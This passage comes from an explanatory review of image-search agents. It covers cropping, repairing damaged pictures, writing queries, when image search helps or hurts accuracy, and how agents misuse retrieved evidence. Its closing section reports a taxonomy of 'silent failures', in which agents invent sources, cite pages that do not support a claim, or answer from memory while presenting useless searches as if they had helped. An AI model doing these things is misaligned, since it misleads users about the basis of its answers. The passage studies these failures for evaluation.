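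Text queries alone did worse than no search on the wearer's-view photographs, probably because the model had to search before it had a name for the object. Adding text queries to the two kinds of image query raised the score by only one point. Image search in this set-up returns information about the entity as well as its name, so it can sometimes supply the missing fact. The restrictions applied only at test time, and a model trained without image search might have learned to write better text queries.

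Even PixSearch's searches usually missed. The correct entity came first in 22% of cases and appeared in the top ten in 41%.

A comparison of PixSearch versions trained in different ways suggests that the crop must contain the right object but doesn't need a perfect outline. One version learned to search without continued practice at outlining objects and largely lost that ability, scoring 14.8 out of 100 on a standard outlining test, against 78.9 for the main version. Its searches put the correct entity first only 5% of the time, and its accuracy on CRAG-MM was 18.5%, slightly below the main version with search turned off. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 71.6 on outlining and matched the main version's accuracy. The versions also differ in other ways, so outlining ability may not fully explain these results.

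### Searching with several crops

A model may need to search with several crops of a picture containing many objects before one returns a useful name. When Zeng and colleagues let models search with crops of VDR-Bench's pictures instead of the whole images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 10.6% to 16.2% and Qwen3-VL-30B's from 6.0% to 17.2%. Some gain was inevitable because of how they chose the entities.

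Zeng and colleagues then added a prompting method called Multi-turn Visual Forcing, which needs no training. With the same search budget, the prompt pushes the model to search with crops of different sizes over several turns, refine them, and check what it finds against the picture.

| Model | No search | Crops and text search | With Multi-turn Visual Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 16.2% | 30.0% |
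| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 13.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.8% | 21.2% | 27.4% |

All five models improved overall with the prompt, Gemini by far the most. But on science and technology, Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 20% to 8% and Gemini from 24% to 22%. The percentages imply only about 50 questions per subject, so Gemini's drop is a single question.

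Zeng and colleagues measured entity recall to check whether the extra searches found the right things. Each question has a list of entities that lead to the answer. A language model judges whether the entities found during the search cover the list, allowing for different wordings and routes. Entity recall is the share of questions that pass, with no partial credit. On a smaller test set, the prompt raised Gemini's entity recall from 13.0% to 32.0% and GPT-5's from 14.0% to 24.4%. This supports the idea that answers improved because the searches found more of the entities.

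Entity recall and accuracy don't always match, however. On the same smaller set, before the new prompt, Gemini answered 18.8% of questions correctly but found the required entities on only 13.0%. On at least 5.8% of questions, it gave the right answer without passing the entity test. It may have guessed, remembered the answer or taken a route that the judge didn't recognise. Vision-DeepResearch-30B, an agent trained for this kind of search, found the entities on 45.0% of questions but answered only 37.8% correctly, so finding the entities didn't always lead to a correct answer.

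Before the new prompt, Qwen3-VL-235B beat all three commercial models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "lazy search", in which models with a lot of stored knowledge tend to reason from memory or avoid the tools, even when the question depends on the picture. Gemini's large gain from a prompt that forces it to search is consistent with this explanation.

The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. Counting searches would test the idea directly, but Zeng and colleagues report only accuracy and entity recall. Without search, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 8.8%, above Gemini and Claude, so it wasn't noticeably less knowledgeable on these questions. It also helped build the benchmark by selecting pictures and checking search results against the crops, and a smaller Qwen model graded the answers. Either could have favoured Qwen3-VL-235B.

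### Repairing a picture before searching with it

Sometimes the agent has the right picture, but its quality is poor. In *Fix Before Search*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made ten damaged versions of each of 4,670 pictures, which gave 46,700 test queries. Their main measure is Recall@5, the share of queries for which the correct document is among the top five results. The table shows how far Recall@5 fell in their main test, which matched InfoSeek pictures to passages in a closed collection.

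| What was wrong with the picture | Fall in Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| It appeared on a screen in a cluttered scene | 98.6% |
| It shared a grid with three other pictures | 80.6% |
| It was rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 49% |
| It was flipped | 33.5% |
| Another object covered part of it | 23.1% |
| Only part of it remained | 19.1% |
| It had visual noise | 12.3% |
| It was blurred | 5.2% |
| It was too dark or too bright | 4.7% |

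Clutter did far more harm than bad lighting. The search system computes one embedding for the whole frame, so other objects change it even when the wanted picture is clear. The two worst cases are extreme examples, in which the wanted picture is one tile in a grid or an image on a monitor. Results also got worse when the picture's edges were missing, which suggests that cropping can cause problems too. A box that cuts off part of a building can remove the feature that identifies it.

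Zhang and colleagues next applied the correct repair for each fault. Rotating or flipping a picture back restores every pixel, so recall returns to its original level. Cropping to the right screen or grid tile recovered most of the loss. Repairing blur and noise helped little, because the repair can't bring back lost detail and can remove more. There was little recall to regain by correcting brightness, on average.

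A small change in lighting can still ruin a single search. In one example, the question "Who designed this building?" accompanies a picture of the Casa de les Punxes in Barcelona. When the picture was overexposed, the search returned an article on Art Nouveau that mentions the architect Lluís Domènech i Montaner, and the model gave his name. After the agent corrected the brightness, the search found the article on the building itself, and the model correctly answered Josep Puig i Cadafalch. Nothing about the first answer would have alerted a user, because Domènech i Montaner was also an Art Nouveau architect from Barcelona.

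Models did much worse when they had to diagnose the fault themselves than when the repairs were supplied. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved little except on rotated and flipped pictures, and some smaller models made certain pictures worse. They tended to choose the same few tools whatever the problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,000 damaged pictures paired with the correct repairs. The fine-tuned model chose tools about as well as GPT-4o or better, and recall improved for nearly every fault.

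That is a good result for a small model, but the same program made the training and test pictures, with the same ten faults. For example, the watermarks all carried the same text, and the cluttered scenes came from four templates. The model may have learned to recognise these kinds of damage. A photograph taken at a slant in poor light, with a thumb over one corner, would be a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Google Lens, a commercial image search service, on 25 InfoSeek questions. Accuracy was 56% with the original pictures, 44% with rotated pictures and 16% with the grids. The correct repairs raised accuracy to 52% for the rotated pictures and 64% for the grids. Each question is worth four percentage points, so the rotation result is a difference of two or three questions. The repaired grids scored higher than the originals, which suggests the test is noisy, but the 40-point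 loss from the grids is large enough to take seriously.

### Writing the text query

Once the agent has identified the entity, its text query should name the entity and the fact it needs. In one PixSearch example, the question is "What's the ideal temperature for this plant?" A search with the image region around the plant identifies it as *Ravenea rivularis*, a palm, and the text query becomes "Ideal temperature for Ravenea rivularis". AVIS made the same kind of substitution in 2023.

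It is easy to leave a name out of a text query even after an image search has found it. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 worked examples of how to generate PixSearch's training data. In one example, an image search identifies Madison Square Garden, but the next query is still "What is the capacity of this arena?" A text search engine doesn't receive the image, so the query needs to include the arena's name.

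Answering some questions requires facts that the questions don't mention. Asked whether a car in a photograph appeared in the film *Pretty Woman*, PixSearch identified the car as a Toyota RAV4, then searched separately for the film's release date and the car's launch date. It dated the film to 1989, a year too early, but correctly dated the car's launch to 1994 and concluded that the car couldn't have been in the film. Searching for the original question might have found nothing, since few people write about which cars don't appear in a film.

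An agent that can't name the entity might search with a description of the picture instead. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple form of this by having BLIP-2, a captioning model from 2023, describe each picture and then searching a text collection with the caption. When the target picture appeared on a screen in a cluttered scene, recall fell to nearly zero. The captioner wasn't given the question, and its captions included irrelevant content from the scene. A vague description can be enough to find an object within a picture, but it makes a poor text query, because "a small propeller plane" matches pages about every small propeller plane.

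### How much better queries improve the answer

In the fixed pipeline, MMSearch-R1 scored more than six points higher than its untrained version. Wu and colleagues credit the gain to better text queries and better use of the search results. Both models submitted the same whole photographs to image search, so the advantage must have come from later steps.

The test can't separate the effect of writing better queries from the effect of reading the retrieved pages better. Part of the gain may come from neither, because training also increased the share of questions the model answered correctly without searching. Giving the untrained model the pages found by the trained model's queries would show how much the queries contribute.

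The value of a query also depends on the search system that receives it. Narayan and colleagues ran MMSearch-R1 with their own search tools, which use a different search index and summarise the image results. It scored 41.3% on InfoSeek, compared with 55.1% in Wu and colleagues' test, and 53.9% on SimpleVQA, compared with 57.4%. The two groups used different graders and different samples of InfoSeek. But stricter grading is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B without search did better in Narayan and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues' (26.4% against 20.1% on InfoSeek). MMSearch-R1 had probably adapted to the tools it trained with. The comparison can't show whether the lower scores came mainly from its queries or from its reading of unfamiliar results.

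### Rewriting a query after poor results

DeepMMSearch-R1's training data includes conversations in which the first text query fails. In one, the question is about the conservation status of a fish. The model identifies the fish as a goldfish and searches for "goldfish IUCN conservation status" (the IUCN keeps the international list of threatened species). The returned summary is about the saddleback clownfish. The model detects the mismatch, adds the scientific name and searches for "goldfish Carassius auratus IUCN Red List status". The second summary is about the right species and gives its status as "Least Concern".

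The same applies to the clownfish example. If the model had accepted the first summary, its answer would have been just as correct, and a grader that checks only the final answer would have given it the same reward. DeepMMSearch-R1's reinforcement learning uses this kind of reward, plus a small component for correct formatting. This reward can encourage query rewriting only on questions where rewriting changes the answer.

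After reinforcement learning, the share of questions on which the model refined a text query rose by 1.54 percentage points on one benchmark and 2.64 on the other. Narayan and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning promotes self-correction. Both increases are small, and they don't measure how often the second query was better than the first.

PixSearch gives a rough idea of how much further searches help. It scored 32.1% on CRAG-MM with at most one search per question, 35.8% with up to two, 36.4% with up to three, and 36.9% with no limit. The extra searches include searches for new facts as well as repeated attempts at the same one, so the gain from rewriting queries alone must be smaller or come mostly from the second search.

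How an agent should revise a failed query depends on what went wrong. New words may be enough if the results describe the correct aircraft but omit its designer, but if they describe the wrong aircraft, the agent needs to search with another crop of the image. After its one image search, DeepMMSearch-R1 can only rewrite the text query, so if it has the wrong name, each new query may return more pages about the wrong aircraft.

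## Why image search can fail to help

Giving a model image search turns some of its wrong answers into right ones and some of its right answers into wrong ones. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

net gain = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ number of questions

A net gain near zero may mean that search changed very few answers, or that it corrected many and spoiled about as many. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of crowded pictures, reports both corrected and spoiled answers for tools that search within a picture rather than on the web. With the tools, two of the models corrected 75 and 63 answers but spoiled 20 and 16, so the losses cancelled about a quarter of the corrections.

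Strong models tend to gain less from search. Let a be a model's accuracy without search, c the share of its wrong answers that search corrects, and s the share of its right answers that search spoils. Then

net gain = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose search corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and makes 10% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 30% accuracy gains 14 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 11. A model that starts at 80% gains 4 and loses 8, for a net loss of 4, even though the search results are just as good.

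A model's answer can change for reasons other than a search. The model may answer differently just because its prompt describes a tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of cropping and zooming, therefore counts right answers lost after a tool call separately from those lost when the tool was available but the model didn't call it. Answers also vary from one run to the next, which adds both to the wrong answers that become right and to the right answers that become wrong.

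### The model already recognises the entity

If a model has already recognised the Spitfire in an image, a search result titled "Supermarine Spitfire" adds no information. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) found signs of this in the strongest of the four models they tested in July 2026 for *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*. They gave each model 200 questions from MMSearch-Plus, with up to ten tool calls per question, and compared its accuracy with and without image search, keeping the other tools the same.

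| Model | Accuracy without image search | Accuracy with image search | Questions answered with image search (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 36.0% | 136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 31.6% | 133 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 22.5% | 175 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 61.3% | 124 |

Image search added 13.9 to 18.9 points for three of the models but only 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wu, Gao and Yang concluded from its trajectories that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the picture before calling any tool. In those cases, an image search returned information the model already had and used one of its ten calls.

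Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less partly because it had fewer wrong answers to correct. Image search reduced its error rate by about 11%, compared with 15% to 22% for the other models, so it still benefited least, but by a smaller margin than in raw points.

The accuracy figures cover only runs that ended in an answer. With image search available, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of tool calls on 76 of the 200 questions and answered 76 of the other 124 correctly. Without image search, its accuracy was 56.5%, so it would have needed to finish about 135 questions to get as many right. That is quite possible, because it would have had more calls left for other tools. Image search may therefore not have increased the number of correct answers across all 200 questions.

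The other three gains are better supported. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had finished all 200 questions without image search, at 19.6% accuracy it would have answered 39 correctly, compared with 49 when it had the tool. The same calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 25 correct answers without image search and 42 with it, and GPT-4o at most 17 without it and about 39 with it.

Wu, Gao and Yang also replaced the pictures with blank images and reran the questions that the models had answered correctly. Only 2 of the 208 answers were still right, and in both cases the question's text was enough to answer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore needed the pictures for these questions, even if it often didn't need to search with them.

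Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have gained little from image search because it often answered without using it, even when it had misidentified the picture. A search might have corrected those errors. The measured gain can therefore understate how much a model would benefit from actually searching, especially if the model is confident in its mistakes.

Agents also search when they don't need to. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that multimodal agents made most of their tool calls on questions that a reference without tools already answered correctly. It describes much of this tool use as a "learned reflex". TAR's results fit that description, since it avoided many image searches without losing accuracy.

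Training can make an agent more likely to search by image. *SimpleSearch-VL* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked examples. Between the 10th and 100th training steps, the share of questions on which it used image search rose from 33% to 74% on BrowseComp-VL, where text search is often enough. For an agent that had first learned by imitation, the share rose from 47% to 60%. But on one question about canvas prints, a trained agent read the name "fineartamerica" in the picture and went straight to text search, which is the right choice when text in the picture identifies its subject.

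### No true match exists, or a lookalike ranks first

Image search can't find a match that isn't in its index. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of video misinformation, tested whether Google Lens could trace edited videos to their originals. The researchers searched for 16 frames from each video separately and collected the top ten results for each frame. These results, up to 160 per video, led to the original for 26% of the videos. Repeated text searches found up to 60% of the originals while examining no more than six candidate videos each.

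Lens worked when a frame matched a thumbnail, a cover image or another picture visible on the web, but search engines don't reliably index frames from the middle of a video. Text search could use the names of people, events and places to find the video's title or description. Finding the original video is harder than naming someone who appears in it, so the 26% probably understates how often Lens could have identified an entity. The result does show that a picture from the web may have no match in the index.

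When no true match exists, the engine may return something that only looks similar. *MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of error in systems that search a closed collection by comparing embeddings. Most of its 1,435 expert-level queries combine pictures with text. The researchers reviewed 30 cases by hand for Ops-MM-Embedding, the best of the systems that embed pictures directly.

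For one agriculture query showing an earthworm, the system ranked a page with a similar-looking microscope image of a nematode above the relevant page about soil fauna. In medicine, similar pictures of eyes led it to pages about the wrong disease. The queries included the question text, but visual similarity outweighed it.

Results varied by subject. The table compares Ops-MM-Embedding with Qwen3-Embedding, a text-only system that received written descriptions of the images. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents rank higher in the first ten results.

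| Subject | Pictures and text | Descriptions and text |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 79.3 | 71.9 |
| Medicine | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| Science | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Humanities | 67.8 | 74.4 |

The system that used the pictures did better only in art. Zhang, Gao and colleagues explain that a search can often match a picture of a painting to the same painting or a very similar one, while two scans of the same disease rarely look alike. The two systems differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the value of the pictures. The explanation is still convincing, because many people reproduce the same painting, while a disease looks different in every patient.

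Some pictures don't show a particular entity for image search to match. In one of Dai and colleagues' failure cases, the picture only suggested the theme of songwriting. Image search returned generic pages about songwriting, so the agent turned to text search. It found that Taylor Swift had entered the Songwriters Hall of Fame and answered with her name, but the reference answer was Ben Peters. The evidence was consistent with the agent's answer, and the picture may not have contained enough to tell the two songwriters apart. If so, the failure was due as much to the benchmark question as to the search.

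An agent can reject some lookalikes if it can see the images in the search results. SimpleSearch-VL's image search returns a small thumbnail with each title and link, and the agent is instructed not to rely on a result whose thumbnail doesn't match. When Dai and colleagues removed the thumbnails at test time, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 69.8% to 66.1%. In some cases, the agent without thumbnails relied on a result that didn't match the picture. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, but the size of the loss is uncertain because three of the test sets had only 100 questions each.

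Image search is more likely to return a lookalike when the query picture is cluttered or damaged. Searching with another view of the same subject sometimes solves this. In a question with two video frames of an aircraft cockpit, SimpleSearch-VL's first search found only generic pages about flight simulators. Searching with the second frame turned up a video about pilot training at United Airlines, which gave the agent the answer.

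### Why benchmarks make matches look easy to find

Many benchmark pictures come from the web, where search engines can find them again. A search with a museum's photograph of a Spitfire may return the museum's page, with the aircraft's name in the title. The engine only has to find a copy of the file to do this; it doesn't have to recognise the aircraft. If a visitor photographs the same Spitfire from another angle, the new photograph has no copy online, so the engine must match it to a different picture.

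Zeng and colleagues call this a "perfect-match bias". It raises c, the share of wrong answers that search corrects, above what users would get with their own photographs. They infer the bias from the large gains that whole-image search produces on older benchmarks, such as 19 points for Qwen3-VL-30B on FVQA. We can't tell from those gains alone how many matches were copies, since an engine that recognised Spitfires from any angle would produce the same gains. Repeating the searches with new photographs of the same entities would measure the bias directly.

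Image search can still help when the database has no copy of the image. In the PixSearch study, whole-image search raised accuracy even on the smart-glasses photographs, which are unlikely to have copies in a database. However, that system searched a collection built for the task, which is much easier than searching the open web.

### A name does not answer the question

Image search mostly supplies the names of people or objects in a picture. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (November 2026) measures how much knowing a name helps on 30,000 questions of three kinds. Some need a different picture from the one supplied, for example to see what a person wore at a particular event. Others describe someone in the picture and ask for a fact about them, such as the birthplace of the man in the red tie. The rest give a fact and ask the model to find the matching person or object in the picture.

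The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B, which both planned the searches and wrote the answers.

| What the model had | Needs another picture | Fact about a pictured entity | Find the entity in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| The correct names, no search | 53.8% | 76.5% | 84.6% |
| The correct evidence, no search | 81.6% | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| All search tools | 62.2% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
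| All except image search | 56.4% | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| All except text-to-image search | 30.8% | 51.3% | 50.1% |

The correct names added 34.7 and 40.0 points on the two kinds of question about the supplied picture, but only 0.6 on questions that needed another picture. Averaged over all 21 models in the study, the gains were about 39 points on questions about the supplied picture and 1 point on those that needed another. Even an image search that always found the right name would hardly help with questions that needed another picture if the model then had to answer from memory.

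A name found by image search can still help if another tool can use it. Removing image search lowered accuracy on the outside-picture questions by 5.8 points, far more than the 0.6 points that names added, probably because the agent used the name in a text-to-image search for the picture it needed.

Searching also helped the agent much less than correct names would have. On the fact questions, all the tools together added 8.9 points, about a quarter of the 34.7 that the names added. On the questions about finding an entity, the tools added 6.9 points, about a sixth of what the names added. Many of these pictures show several people, so the searches may often have failed to connect the right name with the right person. The agent could also have found the names but used them badly.

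*WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) gives further evidence that agents need the pictures as well as the names. When the agent couldn't see returned pictures in later turns, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 56.0% to 46.9%. Even when the trained agent cited the image it needed, its answer was right only 77.8% of the time.

An agent can also identify the subject of an image correctly and still answer the question wrongly. In another of Dai and colleagues' cases, the agent identified the musician Dan Reeder and found the track lists of two of his releases, *Smithereens* and *little bitty songs*. When asked which song appears on both, it answered "Gin Tonic" instead of "Fun Campfire Song", an error that a better image search would not have prevented.

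### Everyday questions in NoteVQA

Most benchmark questions are about facts that someone has already published. *NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 252 questions from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform where people post photographs and ask one another for help. Users ask what is wrong with a plant, whether a piece of jewellery is genuine or whether food has gone off. Only 36 of the questions are mainly requests to identify something.

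In September 2026 the researchers tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on these questions with and without search. With search, it could use text or image queries and read web pages. This raised its accuracy on NoteVQA from 35.7% to 37.7%, compared with gains of 14 to 43 points on ten other benchmark settings.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong without search, right with it | 33 |
| Right without search, wrong with it | 28 |
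| Right both times | 62 |
| Wrong both times | 129 |

The net gain is five answers, or 2.0 percentage points. Only the 61 answers that changed can show whether this gain differs from chance: search corrected 33 and spoiled 28. If it were equally likely to do either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time, so the gain is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8, and even a gain of 8 would be well below those on the other benchmarks.

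Search corrected 20% of the wrong answers but made 31% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.8% without search, the best result on NoteVQA, but search could change its answers at quite different rates.

This was mainly a test of text search, so the result is limited evidence about image search. The agent averaged 6.44 text searches, 1.33 page visits and 0.64 image searches per question. It made slightly more image searches on questions where search corrected a wrong answer (0.70) than on questions where search turned a right answer into a wrong one (0.54), but the difference is too small to mean much.

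The researchers found useful evidence in only 0.12% of the 1,623 text searches (2 searches) and 5.69% of the 334 page visits (19 visits). Even if each of those 21 calls had corrected a different answer, 12 of the 33 corrections would have had no useful evidence from text. Image search may account for some of those 12, but the paper doesn't report how often it produced useful evidence. Others may have changed only because the model answered a second time. Running the model twice without search would show how many answers change anyway.

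Image search should help most with the identification questions, but the agent got only 10 of the 36 right with search, compared with 9 without it. On how-to questions, it got 11 of the 29 right with search, down from 15 without it. Users' own photographs probably have few copies on the web, and the relevant knowledge may exist only in online communities that search engines cover poorly. With groups this small, these explanations are only reasonable guesses.

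Jiang, Zhan and colleagues used a judge model to classify the agent's 157 wrong answers by main cause. It classified 10 (6.4%) as ineffective image search, 11 (7.0%) as poor coverage by text search, and 111 (70.7%) as anchoring, where the agent settles on an early guess and then searches for support instead of testing it. Anchoring also accounted for 21 of the 28 answers that search made wrong.

The 6.4% is not the failure rate of image search, because wrong runs averaged only 0.66 image searches, so some included none and couldn't have failed because of a bad result from one. Each run also gets only one label, which can't record both an agent's anchoring on a guess and the cause of that anchoring. The agent may have anchored because an image search returned a lookalike, or because it skipped the image search that would have corrected the guess.

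The judge was another copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model that had produced and graded the wrong answers, so it may overlook the same things the agent did. The judge attributed 15 of the 157 failures to a subjective reference answer or strict grading, so some of the agent's answers may not have been wrong. Anchoring is probably a common problem, but the 70.7% is a rough indication.

### Results the model did not need

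Search results can lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have answered correctly from memory. Narayan and colleagues compared direct answering with a fixed pipeline of image search followed by text search. The table shows their results from October 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | o3: direct | o3: pipeline | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 80.4% | 51.7% | 72.0% | 38.8% |
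| A-OKVQA | 89.8% | 50.6% | 86.5% | 40.7% |
| SimpleVQA | 53.1% | 35.7% | 48.3% | 35.9% |
| InfoSeek | 48.2% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 45.9% |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | 49.2% | 49.2% | 27.2% | 44.5% |
| DynVQA | 41.7% | 47.4% | 31.2% | 43.2% |

On OK-VQA, o3's accuracy fell by 28.7 points with search. Search must have turned at least 28.7% of all answers from right to wrong, and more if it also corrected some. That is more than a third of the answers that were right without search. Narayan and colleagues explain that models can answer over half of the questions in OK-VQA and A-OKVQA without search, so the results mostly add noise. The same pipeline helped on InfoSeek and DynVQA, where the models lacked more of the facts.

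The pipeline always ran both searches, so the losses can't be attributed to either one. The image search could have returned the wrong object, or the model could have written a poor text query for a question that needed none. On SimpleVQA, Zeng and colleagues found that text search alone lowered accuracy for both of their models while image search alone raised it, which suggests that text search caused the losses there. But they used different tools and models, so the cause in Narayan and colleagues' pipeline may have been different.

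Unneeded results don't always do this much damage. GPT-4o gained about 17 points on the English part of SimpleVQA in Wu, Deng and colleagues' fixed pipeline, but lost about 12 on the same questions in Narayan and colleagues' pipeline. The model started from nearly the same accuracy in both studies, so the difference must come mostly from the search tools, the prompts or the grading.

One difference is that MMSearch-R1's image search showed the model thumbnails and page titles, while Narayan and colleagues' tool returned a written summary of the top five results. If a summary describes the wrong object without expressing any doubt, the model has little chance to notice the mismatch. Nobody has tested this explanation, and removing thumbnails lowered SimpleSearch-VL's score by only about four points, so other differences probably mattered too.

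Du, Sun and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that image results can do harm on their own. They gave models only image search results, and letting a classifier decide when to ignore them raised Idefics2-8B's accuracy on InfoSeek by 3.1 points. Ignoring results can raise accuracy only where they would have turned a right answer wrong, so the image results must have done this for at least 3.1% of questions. This harm is far smaller than the losses in Narayan and colleagues' pipeline.

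Searching with the wrong set of tools can also be worse than not searching. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Qwen3.6-27B answered 53.2% of the outside-picture questions correctly without search, but only 30.8% when it had every tool except text-to-image search. The remaining tools must have turned at least 22.4% of the answers from right to wrong. A plausible reason is that the agent looked for the answer in text, found nothing and abandoned a correct guess.

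### Telling the causes apart

The causes leave different traces, and a researcher who knows the correct entity and answer can test for each one separately.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model already recognises the entity | Ask it to name the entity before it searches | It gives the correct name |
| There is no true match, or a lookalike ranks first | Compare the image results with the correct entity | The entity is missing or appears below a lookalike |
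| A name does not answer the question | Give the model the correct name and no search | It still answers wrongly |
| Unneeded results distract the model | Add image results alone to questions it answered correctly without search | More answers turn wrong than in a repeat run without the results |

More than one cause can apply to the same question. For example, image search might return a lookalike for a question that even the correct name wouldn't answer. A model that still answers wrongly in the third test may also need the name for its next search. Giving it the correct name and then letting it run text and text-to-image searches would show whether the name helps it reach the answer.

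These tests need a known entity, which ordinary questions don't come with. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* uses a judge model to label whether a tool's output was reliable and whether it added anything new to the model's earlier reasoning. An output that isn't new suggests that the model had already recognised the entity, and an unreliable one suggests that the search returned a lookalike. The researchers checked a random 40% of the labels by hand.

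Image search helps most clearly when the model can't name the entity, the web has matching pictures of it, and the name leads to the missing fact. This was often the case for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on MMSearch-Plus. Image search gave each of them at least ten more right answers per 200 questions, even under the least favourable assumption about unfinished runs. SimpleSearch-VL gives an example in which the question asks who plays an animated character in a new film. Image search matched the picture to the Evil Queen from Disney's *Snow White*, and text search then confirmed that Gal Gadot plays her in the 2025 version.

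## Whether agents use search results correctly

An agent can retrieve the right page and still answer wrongly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) measures how often this happens to agents that search only text. Six agents answered the same 830 questions, and on 366 of them some agents retrieved the key evidence while others didn't. On those questions, agents that retrieved the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for agents that didn't.

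### Right evidence, wrong answer

The Dan Reeder case from Dai and colleagues, described in the previous section, is an example that involves an image. SimpleSearch-VL had both track lists but named the wrong song as the one they shared. Checking both lists for the chosen title would probably have caught the error.

*HyperEyes* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identified the right person but still gave the wrong answer. DeepEyesV2, an open agent, was given a picture of six people and asked which party one of them represented when he ran for office in the year he died. It cropped and searched for the people one at a time, and by the sixth round it had identified the right man, the architect Kisho Kurokawa. But it hadn't confirmed that he ever ran for office. It moved on to the others and, after 12 rounds, named a different man and the wrong party. Li and colleagues'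 own agent searched for all six faces at once, then ran a text search on Kurokawa's 2007 candidacy and found the party.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) controlled what two text-only agents, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, received in order to find which step fails. The agents often didn't open a page containing the answer when it was at the top of the first result list. With the decisive passage placed directly in the agent's context, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an irrelevant passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron searched until it hit its limit and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs. Each agent had only about 25 questions, so the effect sizes are rough, but failing to open a page, failing to use its contents and failing to stop searching are clearly separate problems.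 In a separate test, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested whether an earlier mistake makes a model misread good evidence. They gave models passages containing the correct answer, with no search tools, and in some runs added the model's own earlier wrong answer to the conversation. When the wrong answer was stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on it, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. This is better evidence of anchoring than NoteVQA's judge labels, because the passages were the same whether or not the conversation included the wrong answer. An agent that has misidentified a picture may misread its search results in a similar way, though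 these tests used only text.

### Six silent failures

A grader that compares an agent's answer with a reference answer can catch a wrong answer, but it misses faults in how the agent reached a right one. Wu, Gao and Yang call these faults "silent failures" and divide them into six types. The invented examples below all use the Spitfire photograph and the question "Who designed this aircraft?"

| Type | What the agent does | Example |
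|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | Answers without making enough use of the picture | It sees a wartime fighter, assumes a Hurricane and names that plane's designer |
| Over-retrieval laundering | Runs several useless searches, then answers from memory as if they had helped | Four searches find nothing about the designer, and it answers "R. J. Mitchell" anyway |
| Phantom grounding | Cites a real source that doesn't support the claim | It cites an air show page that lists only display times |
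| Wrong evidence, right answer | Gets the right answer through a false step | It takes the plane for a Supermarine S.6B, which Mitchell also designed |
| Cross-modal contradiction | Believes a text result that conflicts with the picture | A caption wrongly calls the plane a Hurricane, and it names the Hurricane's designer |
| Provenance hallucination | Invents a source | It cites a museum page that no tool returned |

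One run can have several of these faults. A modality shortcut happens before the search, laundering happens during it, and the other four concern how the agent uses the results.

Wu, Gao and Yang looked for these faults in the July 2026 runs from the previous section, in which four models each attempted 200 MMSearch-Plus questions with text search, image search, page reading and cropping. For each run, a judge model received the picture, question, reference answer and full record, then marked whether the answer was correct and which of the six faults were present. The results cover only runs that ended in an answer, and the last column is calculated from the percentages.

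| Model | Runs with an answer | Correct | Correct with no flagged fault | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 36.0% | 34.6% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 31.6% | 28.6% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 124 | 61.3% | 54.0% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1 |

The judge found a fault in 16 of about 207 correct answers, so ordinary accuracy modestly overstates how often models reach a correct answer without a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the most when flagged answers were not counted, by 7.3 points, but it also had the most correct answers. The judge flagged 12% of its correct answers and 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which is weak evidence of a difference between the models given so few cases.

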